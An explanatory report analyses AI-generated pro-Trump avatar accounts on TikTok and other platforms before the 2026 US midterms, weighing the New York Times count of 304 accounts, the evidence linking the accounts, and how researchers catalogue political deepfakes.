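# AI-generated pro-Trump influencers before the 2026 US midterm elections

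## What is an AI-generated political influencer?

An AI-generated political influencer is an invented person who is the face of a social media account about politics. The person is created with generative AI, software that produces pictures, video, sound or text on request. Three TikTok clips are examples. In one, a blonde woman films herself with a group of women at a racetrack and says, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." A brunette says the same sentence at a stadium in another, and a redhead says it at a basketball court in the third. All three clips have the same caption, including the missing space: "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!"

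A New York Times investigation by Tiffany Hsu opens by describing three women generated by AI. The Star also published it abroad as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*. The Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts sharing content with AI-generated pro-Trump avatars in the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Each of the three women is an *AI avatar*, a person whose face, body and usually voice are made with generative AI. An *avatar account* is an account that presents an avatar as its owner. The person or organisation that actually runs the account is its *operator*. Viewers of the racetrack clip learn nothing about the operator.

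### Avatars and deepfakes

A *deepfake* is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The 2026 campaign also had many deepfakes. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a lifelike video of a US Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report about other clips, on X, that showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats.

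An avatar depicts nobody real, so nobody can object, as De Niro can, that they never spoke the words in the video. The racetrack blonde's message also contains little to fact-check, since millions of Americans do support Trump, and the deception is in presenting her as one of them.

A single post can include both an invented person and a real one. "Jessica Foster", an invented soldier with a million Instagram followers, appeared in pictures beside Trump and Vladimir Putin. Trump himself posted a video of a platinum blonde avatar who made unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, according to *Fervent and fake* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

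Campaigners use the word "avatar" more loosely. In *AI and the Future of American Politics* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe how two long-shot challengers to Representative Don Beyer had an AI avatar stand in for him at a live debate in 2024 after he declined to attend. That avatar represented a real politician, and the novelty of the AI drew attention to the challengers. By contrast, none of the pro-Trump accounts that the Times reviewed identified its avatar as AI-generated.

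### How a stranger's video finds viewers

Most TikTok users spend most of their time on the For You feed, a stream of videos that TikTok's software picks for each person, largely regardless of whom that person follows. A new account can therefore reach an audience before it has any followers. TikTok also has a Following page, which shows only posts from accounts that the user follows (Pew Research Center, 2024).

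According to TikTok (2023), its software ranks videos by how likely a user is to be interested in them. It draws on what the user has liked, shared, commented on and followed, on details of the video such as its caption, sounds and hashtags, and, with less weight, on settings such as language and country. Strong signs of interest, such as watching a longer video to the end, count for more than weak ones, such as being in the same country as the video's creator. The ranking does not directly use a creator's follower count or the success of their earlier videos, but popular accounts still tend to get more views because more people already follow them.

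TikTok first shows a new clip to a small group of users, mixed in among more popular videos (Tech Brew, 2020). If they respond well, it shows the clip to a larger group, and continues this way until users stop responding well. An operator who posts many clips from many accounts therefore gets many tries, and an unknown influencer can reach hundreds of thousands of people with one successful clip.

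The avatars' appeals to viewers may help their clips spread. "If you voted for Trump, say it loud in the comments," says one avatar described by AFP, promising a new follower in return. The ranking counts comments and follows, among other signals, so each viewer who responds may help the clip reach more people. TikTok also says that it does not recommend duplicated content, which would give an operator a reason to have three different avatars read the same script, though this motive is a guess.

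TikTok's outline may not describe the 2026 feed in every detail. The company's US business passed to an American joint venture that year, and the US algorithm was being retrained on US data, according to PostEverywhere, which sells a tool for scheduling posts. The firm says the basics still apply.

### Four explanations for one video

*Engagement farming* means posting whatever draws views, comments and follows, to earn money from the attention or sell the account. Daniel Schiff, who co-directs the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University, told AFP that many of the pro-Trump avatars had commercial goals and used politics "as a means rather than an end".

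A *content farm* is a business that mass-produces posts, either for its own income or for a client such as a shop, a campaign or a government.

A *covert influence operation* is an organised effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. For example, by 2024 the pro-China network Spamouflage had created large numbers of fake accounts that mimicked American users, some apparently aimed at Republicans and others at Democrats (Fortune, 2024). The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, calls AI-generated video "the new norm" in Russian and Chinese operations.

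*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* is the platforms' own term for accounts working together while misleading people about who they are. The term concerns only conduct, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, enforces its rules regardless of content or ideology, according to its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy. Meta reserves the full term for "adversarial threat actors" who use false identities in sophisticated ways, and uses "inauthentic behaviour" for deceptive networks that fall short of that. Gleicher (2020), then the company's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* of "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive conduct.

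The racetrack clip would fit any of the four. It could have been made by a student hoping to earn money from a large following, a firm that produces clips for paying clients, or a foreign government's propaganda office. The face, script and caption could be identical in each case. The cases differ in who pays and what they want in return, which viewers can't see from the clip.

An account can also move from one category to another. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Washington Post that anonymous accounts built to make money could later serve as a "bot army" for propaganda (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*, 2026). The lack of anything for sale is weak evidence of an account's purpose. PolitiFact examined accounts with AI-made videos of US service members in the Iran war and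 found that many did not appear to seek money. Their operators may have had a political purpose, or may still have been gathering an audience.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, told the Times that the volume of videos from these accounts seemed designed to create an *illusion of consensus*, a false impression that most people hold a view, produced by many apparent speakers repeating it. But TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and concluded that spammers ran them for engagement.

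### What was at stake in November 2026

The elections of 3 November were the first nationwide vote of Trump's second term and decided control of both chambers of Congress. Republicans held the Senate by 53 seats to 47. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats there and three in the House of Representatives, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). The war with Iran was an issue in the campaign. By late August it had lasted six months, and about two-thirds of US adults had told pollsters in July that it was not worth fighting, according to *Republicans face midterm verdict as Iran war drags on* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026).

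*Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that voters put the economy and health care first and the war third, with immigration and crime also among their main concerns. Immigration enforcement had become a national dispute in its own right, and Schwartz (2026), in *The 8 biggest issues that will determine the midterms*, listed "increasingly heavy-handed immigration actions" among the issues likely to decide control of Congress. The avatars' content followed the news closely. Some appeared in military fatigues or dressed as immigration agents, and they talked about abortion and Iran.

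### The stolen faces of 2024

Two years earlier, operators with the same idea had needed photographs of real women. "Luna", presented as a 32-year-old Trump supporter from Wisconsin, joined X in March 2024 and gained nearly 30,000 followers. One post, which paired a beach selfie with a question about whether Trump should be president forever, got about 54,000 views. The photographs were of Debbie Nederlof, a German optician and part-time model who did not know they were being used to support Trump.

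*'My identity is stolen'*, a CNN report by Polglase, Munsi and colleagues, told her story in August 2024. Working with the Centre for Information Resilience, a nonprofit investigative group, the reporters identified 56 profiles on X that appeared to belong to one coordinated pro-Trump campaign, and found photographs of 17 real European women among them. According to Arab News, the centre's own report put the number of accounts with such stolen images at 16. Part of the method was reverse image search, which finds other places on the web where a picture appears. Many of the pictures had been edited to add Trump slogans to plain clothing.

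The profiles also gave themselves away by reposting one another, making similar mistakes in English and working from what looked like shared scripts. Almost all of them used some version of "if you support Trump, I want to follow you", which resembles the line at the racetrack. X removed most of the accounts in the day before CNN published. CNN saw no indication that the Trump campaign was involved, and nobody established who was behind the accounts.

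Accounts were already using generated faces and voices that year, but mostly not together. Some of the 56 profiles seemed to have AI-made portraits. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) shows more faces that were probably generated, including one of a person in a T-shirt with the word "TRUIP". On TikTok, PolitiFact found accounts that played AI-sounding voices over photographs of Trump.

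By 2026, an operator could give an invented person both a face and a voice. Better tools had also made it easier to keep that person consistent across many photos and videos and to place them beside real public figures, the Washington Post reported. "Jessica Foster," for example, was shown walking across a tarmac with Trump on the day the strikes on Iran began, a scene that an account using stolen holiday photos could not have produced.

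The change also removed two of the ways in which the 2024 accounts were exposed. A reverse image search can't find an original for a freshly generated face, and there is no real person like Debbie Nederlof to complain. The change also weakened a clue to who runs such accounts. Emily Horne, a former head of policy communications at Twitter, told CNN that the 2024 network probably had sustained, coordinated activity behind it, partly because manipulating so many individual images was hard to automate and keep up. She thought a hostile state was possible, but could not confirm a link. Once software does that work, a large supply of polished pictures is only weak evidence of the operator's size or resources.

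### Timeline, December 2025 to November 2026

- 14 December 2025: The Instagram profile of "Jessica Foster" goes live, by some accounts; AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) prefers 27 November, the date of her first post.
- January 2026: The New York Times begins tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok, as Hsu reports.
- 15 January 2026: An avatar whose content Trump has reposted makes her TikTok debut with a heavy foreign accent, and has an American one the next day, according to the Times text in The Star.
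- February 2026: The war with Iran begins, as Mesa notes.
- Early March 2026: Press reports about "Jessica Foster" start to appear, according to the AI Incident Database.
- 21 April 2026: WIRED describes the Indian medical student behind the avatar "Emily Hart", as ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) recounts.
- 11 May 2026: AFP reports, in The Star, that it is still unclear who is behind the pro-Trump avatar accounts.
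- 16 October 2026: Bloomberg reports that Russian operators are using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire.
- 24 October 2026: The count of AI-made campaign commercials has passed 200, with no federal regulation of the practice, writes Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.
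- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress and flip seven Republican-held Senate seats, as Mesa reports.

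## What did the New York Times find on TikTok?

The New York Times began tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok in January 2026 and counted at least 304 accounts. Some had disappeared by the time it published Hsu's article in April.

Most of the avatars could pass for ordinary, if unusually good-looking, Americans. They gazed flirtatiously at the camera while talking about the war in Iran, abortion or the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny. The accounts posted rapidly about the "radical left" and "America First".

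Some accounts also posted AI-generated content about entertainment, sports and religion, and a few sold hair removal cream or tours to China, Hsu reports. Several looked like romance scams, in which someone uses a fake identity to start an online relationship and get money from the other person. Hsu judged that some accounts were run more to gain followers and comments than to promote politics, while many others seemed designed to manipulate political opinion. Hsu inferred these motives from the posts, whereas TikTok attributed all 304 accounts to spammers.

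### Followers, views and dates

Several of these unlabelled accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, according to Hsu.

The follower and view figures describe the most successful accounts and posts. Hsu gives no total for all 304 accounts and no figure for a typical one, so most may have had small audiences. Even the larger accounts were small compared with "Jessica Foster", who passed a million Instagram followers in about four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

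On nearly all the accounts, the first visible video was less than a year old. This is equally consistent with someone setting up the accounts for the midterms and with the accounts appearing because tools for making videos of invented people had become good and cheap. Some accounts may also be older than they look, since an owner can delete earlier videos and start again with a new face. According to the text in The Star, it is hard to tell exactly when or where the accounts began.

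### Signs that accounts were linked

"Many of the accounts are clearly linked," Hsu writes. Several clusters of accounts used identical wording, imagery, profile pictures and sound effects. The same characters appeared on more than one account, including a blonde in braids and a billowy dress on a farm in evening light, a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. Some accounts followed one another.

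The accounts' shared wording included mistakes, such as the missing space in the racetrack caption. At least 13 accounts had the biography "Republican&Proud Of you support Trump let me know", followed by flags and hearts, according to the text in The Star. "Of" is presumably a slip for "If", and 13 people writing independently would not all make it, so most of these accounts must have copied the line from one another or from a common source.

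A second script appeared during one week in the spring, when ten accounts posted videos of women in military fatigues delivering a similar line with the same unnatural cadence. Hsu transcribes it as "If this offends — you good — keep scrolling". The writer probably meant "If this offends you, good, keep scrolling", and the speech software paused in the wrong places. Someone imitating a popular video would be unlikely to reproduce those pauses, so the ten accounts more likely used the same recording or put the same script through the same software.

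All this is good evidence of copying, but weaker evidence that one operator ran the accounts. Anyone can copy a caption from a successful account or repost its videos. TikTok lets users add the sound from someone else's video to their own. Two unconnected operators could buy clips from the same supplier. Some of these avatars also promised to follow anyone who commented, so unconnected accounts using that tactic could easily end up following one another.

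The signs also don't cover the whole group equally. Hsu describes several clusters and does not present the 304 accounts as a single network. She does not say how many clusters there were, or how many accounts had no visible link to any other. She gives counts only for the biography (13 accounts) and the fatigues script (ten). If those 23 accounts were all different and all among the 304, they would make up about 8 per cent of the group. The share of linked accounts could be much higher, because Hsu does not count the accounts that shared characters, pictures or sounds.

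In 2024, CNN exposed 56 pro-Trump profiles on X and treated them as one campaign. The Times found more than five times as many accounts, but claimed a weaker connection between them. "This really is the first time I have seen something like this," Eric Nelson, an analyst at the security firm Alethea who helped with the investigation, told the Times.

### The stilted English

Most of the accounts claimed to come from a US state, but their English was often stilted or ungrammatical. In captions, they called Trump their favourite "presidont". They described themselves as "sharing you the truth" and asked viewers to "follow me first if like my live", according to the text in The Star. "Live" may be a slip for "life" or refer to live broadcasts on TikTok.

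The errors suggest that people who were not fluent in English wrote at least some of the captions themselves. A chatbot would have corrected "presidont" in seconds, so the operators either didn't notice the mistakes or didn't think they mattered. The mistakes may not have mattered, since researchers told the Times that comments under the posts suggested many users took the avatars for real people.

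The poor English makes it less likely that the accounts belonged to the people they claimed to be, but the repeated faces had already shown that they didn't. It is much less useful for working out who paid for the posts, since an American business or a foreign government could hire workers abroad to write captions. A misspelling can also be deliberate, for instance to get past a filter for particular words.

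### The account whose avatar kept changing

The Times began watching one account in early February, just after it started posting. Its avatar was then a brunette with brown eyes, sitting in a car. By the time the article appeared, the account had posted 37 videos, roughly one every two days, and the avatar had changed six times. According to the text in The Star, the changes included blonde hair and blue eyes.

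Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who co-directs the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue, suggested that some accounts might be making tiny changes to their avatars to target certain audiences. This is plausible, though an operator can't choose who sees an unpaid post. An altered avatar could reach a different audience only if different people responded to it and TikTok then showed the clip to more people like them.

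The operator may instead have been testing which face drew more views, without a particular audience in mind, by posting the same kind of message with a brunette and then with a blonde. The changes might also have been meant to stop TikTok from treating the clips as duplicates. Or they might have been partly accidental, since video software does not always produce the same face twice, although that would not easily explain a complete change of hair and eye colour.

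Jackson Schiff's suggestion remains a hypothesis because Hsu reports neither the views for each version of the avatar nor the order of the changes. Those details would help to separate these explanations. If the operator was testing faces, the later videos should mostly have used whichever face had drawn the most views, whereas an operator trying to reach several audiences should have kept several faces in use.

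The operator seems to have been counting on people seeing single clips in their For You feeds, at least while the account was new. Anyone who scrolled through the 37 videos on the account's profile would have seen the woman's eyes change colour, but someone who saw only one clip would not have noticed.

### The avatar that Trump reposted

Trump reposted the platinum blonde's attack on Gavin Newsom. She had more than 51,000 TikTok followers by April, according to the text in The Star. She had a foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one the next day. The switch suggests that the operator wanted her to sound American. The foreign accent is not good evidence of where the operator lived, because a synthetic voice can have any accent.

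AFP reported in The Star that Trump shared her video on Truth Social, his own social network. Neither AFP nor the Times says when he shared it or gives the details of her allegations. He probably shared it on the night of 28 January, when he posted 56 times in an hour by the count of Newsom's press office. The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree* describes one of those posts as an AI-generated video of a blonde newscaster. She claimed that Newsom was being "pushed to resign" over a scheme in which his office laundered drug money with Mexican cartels.

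The descriptions of the newscaster and the TikTok avatar match well. Both involve a blonde AI-generated woman, an accusation of corruption against Newsom and a post by Trump early in 2026. No published account states outright that the two are the same, but if they are, the avatar's account was 13 days old when Trump shared her video.

Newsom's office replied on X the same night that "the AI robot is lying" and that the governor was not Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord. The California section of Dale's fact-check for CNN, *Trump twice promotes phony claim that Walmart is closing 250 California stores*, is mostly about another video that Trump shared that night, which claimed that Walmart was closing stores because it could not afford a minimum wage of $22 an hour. Walmart told CNN that it planned no such closures, and the state's minimum wage was $16.90. Dale mentioned the other story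 about Newsom only briefly, calling it "even wilder but equally fake".

IBTimes UK's *Trump Posts 56 Times in One Hour* reports that law enforcement agencies, federal investigators and fact-checkers had all confirmed that Newsom has no connection to drug cartels. But it names none of them and treats the $22 minimum wage as real, so it adds little to Dale. Nobody has produced evidence of a cartel connection.

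Tani (2026), in *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, traced the Walmart story to a YouTube channel called @MeganWright62, which mostly posted sensational AI-generated videos about companies leaving California and shops running out of food. Nothing published connects that channel to the TikTok avatar. Invented news about California was common by then, and Newsom's staff told Tani they had been trying to get hundreds of channels removed, including this one.

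Some of the avatar's 51,000 TikTok followers in April may have found the account through Trump's repost or the news coverage that followed. Trump had 11.6 million followers on Truth Social, according to The Daily Beast, more than 200 times as many as the avatar had on TikTok. Hsu does not report how many followers the avatar had before the repost. The account's size is therefore a poor guide to what an avatar could achieve on TikTok without a famous supporter.

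This avatar made specific accusations against Newsom that journalists could check. Most of the posts Hsu quotes are more like the greeting at the racetrack, which contained no such accusations.

### What "at least 304" measures

The Times counted 304 accounts but did not count the operators or avatars behind them. The accounts could belong to one company, 304 individuals or any number in between. One avatar could also appear on several accounts, and one account could use several avatars. Hsu describes the accounts as "sharing the content", so some may have only reposted other people's videos.

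The figure is also a running total for January to April. Some accounts had vanished before the article came out, so the number active on any one day was lower.

The Times's count is a minimum, and the paper could not know how many accounts it had missed or whether they were like the ones it found. Andrew Yoon of CivAI told AFP that such content is increasingly difficult to detect, "especially when made by sophisticated operators", The Star reports. A reporter is more likely to notice an avatar who misspells "president" or stands in front of a warped American flag, another flaw that Hsu mentions. The accounts in the count may therefore look clumsier than pro-Trump avatars on TikTok overall. If the reporters used shared captions or follower lists to get from one account to the next, they would also have found linked accounts more easily than isolated ones.

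Nobody outside the Times can tell how large these effects were, because no full description of its method or list of the accounts is known to be public. The article does not explain which searches the reporters ran or how they decided that a person on screen was AI-generated. Alethea published a short statement about its part in the investigation, but it doesn't describe a method or name any accounts. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* names one TikTok account, @perezfernandaus, as an example. Without the full list, other researchers can't repeat the count or look for signs that the Times missed, and this gets harder as TikTok removes the accounts.

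The count could also be too high if reporters mistook a real person using a beauty filter for an avatar, but this is probably a small problem. A face that appears on several accounts under different names is unlikely to belong to a real influencer. TikTok also reviewed all 304 accounts and, in the statement the Times reported, did not defend any as genuine. But the company was looking for spam and covert operations, so its review did not directly test whether each person was artificial.

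Other news organisations soon repeated the number, which can make it look better supported than it is. The Decoder took its figure from the Times, and AFP wrote of "hundreds" that US media had detected, but neither did its own count. The Washington Post had independently reported the phenomenon a month before Hsu's article. Its report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, described AI-generated women posing as Trump-supporting soldiers, truckers and police officers on TikTok, Instagram and X, but did not estimate how many there were.

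The 304 accounts can't show how AI-generated avatars were split between the parties, because the Times set out to track pro-Trump posts. A search that starts from one side's slogans will mostly find that side's accounts. The paper reported that neither it nor the researchers it consulted had found similar left-leaning networks, but it did not explain how thoroughly anyone had looked.

The view counts need the most caution. A post with 500,000 views has not necessarily reached 500,000 people, and Hsu warns that bots may have inflated the engagement. Bots can also write admiring comments, so the comments are weaker evidence that viewers believed in the avatars. The article doesn't break down viewers by country, and some may have had no vote in November.

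### Later reporting by the Times

The Times published at least two more investigations of online persuasion before the election, but neither was a follow-up on the 304 accounts. The first, *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, September 2026), identified more than 100 real people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 per post for videos about affordability. One of them appeared on TikTok as "Drew", a young man near Dallas struggling with grocery bills. He later admitted that it was all paid for and that he didn't live in Texas.

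One of Drew's videos had nearly 3 million views, about six times as many as Hsu reports for the most popular avatar posts. The figures come from separate investigations, and bots could have inflated either. Still, the comparison shows that an operator did not need AI to reach a large audience with an invented ordinary American. Bensinger and Thompson also found similar paid campaigns for other causes, including one for a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles.

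The second investigation, in October, covered AI-generated campaign advertising. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the Times's finding that Republican campaigns and allied political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, produced more than 80 per cent of the ads. The Times could calculate that share because it knew who had produced the ads, information it lacked for the avatar accounts.

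## What did Purdue University and other investigators add?

The Times counted accounts only on TikTok. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and Eric Nelson of Alethea found nine on YouTube, according to the Times article in The Star. The Washington Post had already reported similar avatars on X, so investigators had found them on at least five platforms by late April 2026, but the total number of accounts is much harder to determine.

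### The lab and its dozen accounts

GRAIL studies the social and ethical effects of AI and how governments deal with it. The lab also maintains an archive of AI laws and policies. Its co-director Kaylyn Jackson Schiff is a political scientist who works mainly with statistics and experiments, according to Purdue University. Daniel Schiff, the other co-director, teaches technology policy and, according to The Express Tribune, has studied thousands of deepfakes. Purdue University discloses that funders of the two directors' research include the US National Institute of Justice, the foundation Arnold Ventures and Google, which owns YouTube.

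The Times does not name the dozen accounts, say how many were on each platform or explain how the lab found them. AFP wrote in May that GRAIL had tracked "numerous such accounts" on the same three platforms. The lab may have found more by then, or AFP may have meant the same dozen.

GRAIL does not seem to have published a study of the dozen accounts. Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists publications into 2026, including work on deepfakes and on detecting AI-generated faces, but no paper on avatar accounts. Without a published study, other researchers can't check whether the dozen used the same scripts or characters as the 304 accounts on TikTok. A shared character could point to an operator or supplier working across several platforms.

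### How the deepfakes database works

The lab has published much more about its Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection of fake political images and videos. Christina Walker, a doctoral student at Purdue, created it with the two directors. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the method. The paper won a prize from a Northwestern University centre that works on the safety of machine intelligence, which announced the award in *Tracking Political Deepfakes*.

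To qualify, a fake must show or comment on a prominent political figure or group, or on an important social issue or event. Walker and her co-authors use the word "deepfake" broadly, including entirely synthetic images and "cheapfakes", which are made with less sophisticated techniques. A clip of an invented woman praising Trump could qualify because it comments on a prominent politician, even though the woman doesn't imitate a real person.

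The researchers began collecting cases in June 2023 and added older ones going back to 2017. They started with US material and left out audio-only fakes, partly to keep the work manageable and partly because people tend to believe what they see. They also exclude highly incendiary sexual or violent content.

The researchers start with news reports about a prominent fake, then follow links from those reports to other articles and social media posts, which may lead them to further fakes. This method, called snowball sampling, is a practical way to find material that has attracted public attention, but it is unlikely to find a clip that no journalist or prominent user has noticed.

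A coder then fills in the fields by hand. For the racetrack clip, the coder would save the video and record its views, likes, comments and shares. The database has separate fields for the source of a fake and the person who shared it, since these are often different people. The sharer's fields would hold the TikTok account's name and follower count. The source's name and location would stay empty, because nobody has identified the operator.

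The coder would also note whether the account presented the clip as real, whether it had a label or watermark, and whether the picture had visible flaws, such as extra fingers. Other fields cover the target of the fake, the target's response, the events behind the fake and the policy area. Another field covers the post's story, including its hero (presumably Trump in the racetrack clip) and villain.

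The purpose of the clip would be harder to code, because a coder can see what a post says about Trump but has to guess why someone posted it. Walker and her co-authors acknowledge that coding a goal involves "subjectivity and inference". They mention goals such as political interference, damage to a reputation, satire, entertainment and education, and a coder can choose more than one. They do not mention making money, which may have been the only goal of some avatar accounts.

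The database records the harm a fake depicts separately from the harm it causes. For example, a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon depicted violence, but the harm it caused was a brief fall in the US stock market. Coders who record actual harm must cite evidence, such as a news report. The racetrack clip depicts no harm, and nobody has reported any specific harm from it.

Walker and colleagues warn that political harm is hard to trace to a single fake because people see many messages and counter-messages over time. This is a particular problem with avatars, since each clip may be trivial and any effect would probably come from seeing many of them.

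The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a separate monitor of AI incidents and has been less cautious about harm. *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), an entry in the monitor, classifies the avatars as having already done harm because they are "actively shaping public opinion". Neither the Times nor GRAIL measured any change in opinion. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated, and the OECD says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

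### Why the database can't show how common fakes are

Walker and her co-authors hoped the database would help show how common political deepfakes are. It can show which kinds of fakes drew attention and how they portrayed politicians, and other researchers can use it to test detection software. But its size depends on what journalists cover and how much time the coders have, as well as on how many fakes exist.

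Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) had the same difficulty when they built an archive of AI use in the 2024 elections. They asked political consultants for examples but received very few, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. They also invited submissions from the public, but research assistants did most of the collecting, partly by checking political ads on Meta and Google one at a time for a small grey line that said "digitally created". The archive ended up with 71 examples, according to CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* (2025).

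Purdue's database then had just under 500 examples, seven times as many as CSMaP had found. CSMaP attributes the difference to the wider scope of Purdue's project, which went back to 2017 and included posts by ordinary users as well as campaign material. Even so, the NYU researchers thought that 500 was "nowhere near representative" of the AI-generated political content online. Since two competent teams studying much the same subject got such different counts, neither figure is a good guide to the real total.

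*Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence* (Schonauer, 2026) summarises a Guardian report that, by April 2026, GRAIL had catalogued more than 1,000 English-language social media posts with fake images or videos since the start of 2025. That is more than 60 a month, compared with about five a month for the earlier total of just under 500, which covered 2017 to March 2025.

Part of this increase is surely real, since the tools had become cheaper and better and politicians were using them openly. But the two rates are not strictly comparable. The researchers had to collect fakes from before 2023 retrospectively, and many early ones had probably disappeared or been forgotten. In 2023 they also planned to accept reports from the public and to explore automated collection. If they have done either, the database would have grown faster even if the number of fakes had not changed. The database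 also covers many kinds of political fakes, so the 1,000 posts are not a count of avatars.

CSMaP proposed that platforms add a yes-or-no field to their downloadable records of political ads, showing whether an ad used AI. This would have saved the research assistants a lot of time scrolling. It would not have identified the pro-Trump avatars, because they appeared in ordinary posts and the accounts the Times reviewed did not disclose the use of AI. To estimate how common avatars were, researchers would need a random sample of the posts people saw and a reliable way to recognise the avatars among them.

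### Darkfakes, glowfakes, foefakes and fanfakes

In November 2025, both GRAIL directors and four colleagues published a way of sorting the fakes in the database. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, ask whether a fake is realistic and whether it portrays its subject positively or negatively. The answers give four types:

- A *darkfake* is realistic and negative, such as a convincing video of a candidate confessing to a crime. Andrew Cuomo's team released one about Zohran Mamdani, his opponent in the race for mayor of New York.
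- A *glowfake* is realistic and positive. Cuomo's team also showed Cuomo doing various jobs around the city.
- A *foefake* is unrealistic and negative, like a picture of an opponent as Darth Vader. Gavin Newsom made one to criticise Trump's renovation of the White House ballroom.
- A *fanfake* is unrealistic and positive. The White House has posted images of Trump as Superman and as a Jedi.

The researchers applied these types to a sample of 70 fakes from the 2024 presidential election. They classified 43.5 per cent as fanfakes, 34.8 per cent as foefakes, 11.6 per cent as darkfakes and 10.1 per cent as glowfakes. These percentages fit counts of 30, 24, 8 and 7, which total 69, so one item was apparently left unclassified. The fanfakes and foefakes, nearly four-fifths of the sample, were too unrealistic to fool many people, but they might still have influenced viewers through humour or emotion.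 Several fanfakes, for example, paired Trump with P'Nut, an Instagram-famous squirrel whose killing by animal control had angered opponents of government overreach.

The sample is small and has the same bias towards fakes that drew attention. An absurd picture of a famous politician is easy to notice and fun to write about, but people might never identify a successful realistic fake. The results are a good reason not to assume that most political deepfakes are meant to deceive, though they can't show how rare deceptive ones are.

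Of the four types, an invented Trump supporter is probably closest to the glowfake, since the avatars look realistic and praise Trump. But it does not fit neatly, because a glowfake typically shows a politician in a flattering scene that never happened, and Trump does not appear in the racetrack clip.

Other posts by avatars are easier to classify. The pictures of "Jessica Foster" beside Trump were close to glowfakes, because they showed him in realistic scenes that never happened. The platinum blonde's accusations against Newsom resemble a darkfake, although a typical darkfake impersonates its victim and she was an invented accuser. One account could post several types in a week, so the scheme is better for sorting posts than accounts.

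It also doesn't account for repetition. Three women reading the same line would count as three similar fakes, but the important fact is that they share a script. Wack and colleagues do recommend asking who created a fake and for what purpose. For the avatars, those questions matter more than how realistic a single clip looks.

### Alethea's nine YouTube accounts

Alethea sells services that help companies deal with online threats. In its statement, it mentions only "several" YouTube accounts; the figure of nine comes from the Times. Neither the statement nor the Times describes the accounts' audiences or videos.

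Alethea writes that its accounts added to "the network already surfaced" by the Times and GRAIL. The word "network" implies that the accounts are connected, which nobody has demonstrated. The Times described several linked clusters on TikTok, and Alethea offers no evidence that the YouTube accounts belonged to any of them. Alethea also has a commercial reason to make the problem sound organised, since it tells organisations in the same statement that insight into such content is "critical". This doesn't cast doubt on the nine accounts themselves, but they show only that avatars of this kind had reached YouTube.

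### AFP's examples

AFP's report, published by The Star in May 2026, describes a TikTok video in which a woman in a red MAGA hat asks, "Where are all my MAGA friends at?" She is the avatar who offers to follow anyone who comments, and she says she is from Texas. Another video shows a teenage girl on a beach with an American flag fluttering behind her. The message "Trump is the future of America" appears as on-screen text, so the operator did not need to give her a convincing voice.

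On Instagram, an avatar described as a "MAGA patriot" says, to the Village People's "YMCA", that she "came out of the closet as a Trump supporter". Most of the lines the Times quoted were greetings or slogans, but this one tells a personal story. It suggests that she used to hide her views, and perhaps that others still do. Viewers can't check the story, which is about a person who doesn't exist.

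The biography of a pro-Trump avatar on Instagram directed visitors to a website selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. This shop depended on the avatar's politics, unlike the hair removal cream that the Times found on TikTok, which could have been sold to anyone. The shop is direct evidence that at least one operator was trying to make money from Trump's supporters, which fits Daniel Schiff's view that profit was the main motive. AFP does not say whether anyone bought the art.

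AFP does not name these accounts or give their follower numbers. It chose them as examples and did not try to count anything, so they cannot show which messages were typical. Some may be among the accounts that the Times or GRAIL found.

### Why the counts don't add up to a total

| Who | What they found | Where | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | At least 304 accounts | TikTok | Tracked posts from January 2026; search method not published |
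| GRAIL | About a dozen more accounts | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook | Not published |
| Alethea | Nine accounts | YouTube | Not published |
| AFP | A handful of examples | TikTok, Instagram | Selected for a news report |
| GRAIL's database | More than 1,000 posts since the start of 2025 | Social media, in English | Snowball sampling from news reports, coded by hand |

The first three rows add up to about 325 accounts, and the Times's wording suggests that the rows don't overlap. This total includes only the accounts that three teams happened to find by April. Like the Times's own count, it measures accounts rather than avatars or operators.

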